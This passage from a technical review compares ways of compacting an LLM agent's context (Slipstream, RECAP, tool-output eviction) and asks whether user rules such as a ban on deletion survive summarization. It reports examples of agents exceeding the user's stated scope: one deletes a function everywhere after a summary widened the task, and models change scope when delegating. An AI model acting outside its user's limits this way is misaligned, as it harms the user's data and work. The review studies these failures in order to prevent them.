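### Checking the summary against the agent's next steps

A summarizer has to predict what the agent will need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) tests that prediction by letting the agent continue with its full context while the summarizer works in parallel. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps in web searches and 3.7 in software repairs. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If the judge scores the summary below seven out of ten, the system tries to repair it, and falls back on ordinary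 compaction if the repair fails.

One example is a change of scope. The task was to remove the calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. An ordinary summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. Most errors were simpler omissions, which caused about 90% of the failures.

Slipstream raised the share of tasks solved by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on software repairs and by 1.3 to 4.6 on web searches, depending on the model and the compaction threshold. It also cut the average time per task by 11 to 40%. Summarizing in parallel without the judge gave most of the time savings but didn't improve accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the judge. The judge rejected no more than 8.5% of the summaries in any setting. Judges with only two or three billion parameters gave most of the gain.

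The judge can test only the information those few steps use. In web searches, 97% of the errors the researchers traced appeared in the first step after compaction, and in software repairs 88% appeared within three steps. But a ban on deletion may not matter until much later. An agent that is still paging through a mailbox doesn't rely on the ban, so a summary that omits it could pass the check. The experiments measured task success, not how many of the user's rules the summaries kept.

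### Training with compaction in the loop

RECAP trains the agent so that it behaves after compaction as it would have with its full context. The model writes a summary $m$ and continues from the shorter context $\tilde h$. The researchers then compare its choices with those the same model would have made from the original context $h$. They define the distortion caused by the summary as

$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde h, s_j)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)\right].$$

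Here $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and $s_j$ is the text between the compaction and token $j$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Training rewards the model for solving the task and penalizes the summary as a whole for distortion. A separate signal moves each later token toward what the model would have written with the full context.

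The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token context. Compared with training on task success alone, RECAP raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on web-search questions and from 46.8% to 51.1% on software repairs. The search gain is uncertain because accuracy varied between evaluation runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for RECAP and 1.5 for the comparison. Penalizing the summaries alone did not reliably help, as it lowered accuracy to 56.7% on searches and raised it to 47.9% on repairs.

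The study did not test side constraints. In principle, the training should discourage violations, because a model that could still see a ban on deletion would rarely choose to delete. But the penalty covers only the actions before the next compaction, so a summary can drop a rule needed only later without being penalized. Also, at the second compaction, the "original" context used as the reference already contains the first summary, so it lacks any rule that summary dropped.

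### Summarizing less

Much of an agent's context is old tool output, which software can delete without a summarizer. Unlike summarizing everything, this leaves the user's words unchanged. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Lindenbauer and colleagues found in 2025 that agents solved as many software tasks when old output was replaced with placeholders as they did with summarization, and at lower cost. Both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it.

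*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* compared several methods in OpenCode, with compaction at 160,000 tokens. The table gives the PaperBench scores.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary (baseline) | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Old tool output removed as well | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Full history also saved to a file | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | About 0.24 |
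| Earlier reasoning removed before summarizing | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method was clearly better than the baseline on any of the three benchmarks, and on ProgramBench the choice of method made no significant difference. The PaperBench scores come from three papers with two runs each, so only large differences are informative. A method that works for one model can do badly with another.

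Saving the full history to a file preserves every word of the user's request. The summary gives the file's location, but the agent still has to decide to look. It will notice if it needs a missing fact, but nothing alerts it when the summary omits a rule. Saving the file did not improve task scores, but that does not settle whether it protects rules, since the same study found that scores can hold steady while rules disappear.

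Structured eviction drops parts of the history and leaves the rest word for word. Its effect on an objective depends on what it drops. Discarding the oldest messages first did worst in Chen's tests, because the rule was in the first message. Chen notes that earlier research on eviction and summarization measured accuracy and speed, not whether rules survive.

Splitting a job among several agents, each with its own context, also reduces the need for compaction. The OpenCode researchers leave this to future work. Splitting the job replaces summaries with delegated requests, but Stojanovska and colleagues found that a model can change the scope of a request when it delegates.

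### Reasons, priorities and repeated compaction

Most of these methods aim to protect rules or task progress, not the reasons, priorities and doubts that came with them.

| Method | Reasons, priorities and doubts | Evidence over repeated compactions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the request | Kept as the user wrote them | Task scores in RECAP, with contexts as short as 16,000 tokens |
| Pinning | Kept only if the pinned text includes them | The main results cover one compaction |
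| Extracted list | Mostly left out | None, single compactions only |
| Prompt asking for constraints | Kept only if the summarizer includes them | Most rules gone by the 30th ProgramBench summary |
| Checking against next steps | Checked only if those steps use them | Task scores only |
| Training with compaction | Protected only if they affect the next actions | Task scores only |
| Full history in a file | Kept, but the agent has to look them up | Task scores only |

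The extractor's prompt excludes background facts that don't imply a rule. The extractor might turn the email user's second sentence into "Do not delete emails without confirmation" and drop the contract dispute. It would probably also leave out the remark that booking-system mail is "probably useless."

Extracting the rules into a list is still a kind of retelling, but it happens only once. If the extractor finds a rule with probability $q$ and the software copies the list from then on, the chance that the rule is still there after $n$ compactions is $q$. If the rules are instead summarized repeatedly, and each summary keeps a remaining rule with probability $p$, the chance is $p^n$. With $q$ and $p$ both at 90%, the list would still have 90% of the rules on average after ten compactions, and the summaries would have 35%. Compliance over a long session needs its own test, because an agent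 can also break a rule that is in its context.

For many agents, a simpler design would preserve more of the objective. The software would keep every user message word for word, in order, and summarize only the agent's work and the tool output. This would keep the user's reasons and doubts, along with later changes and revocations, and no model would have to decide what counts as a rule. The tool-use and research histories in CONPACT contain few user messages, so keeping them all would often take up little space. A chat with hundreds of messages, or a user who pastes in long documents, would need something more selective. None of these studies tested this design.
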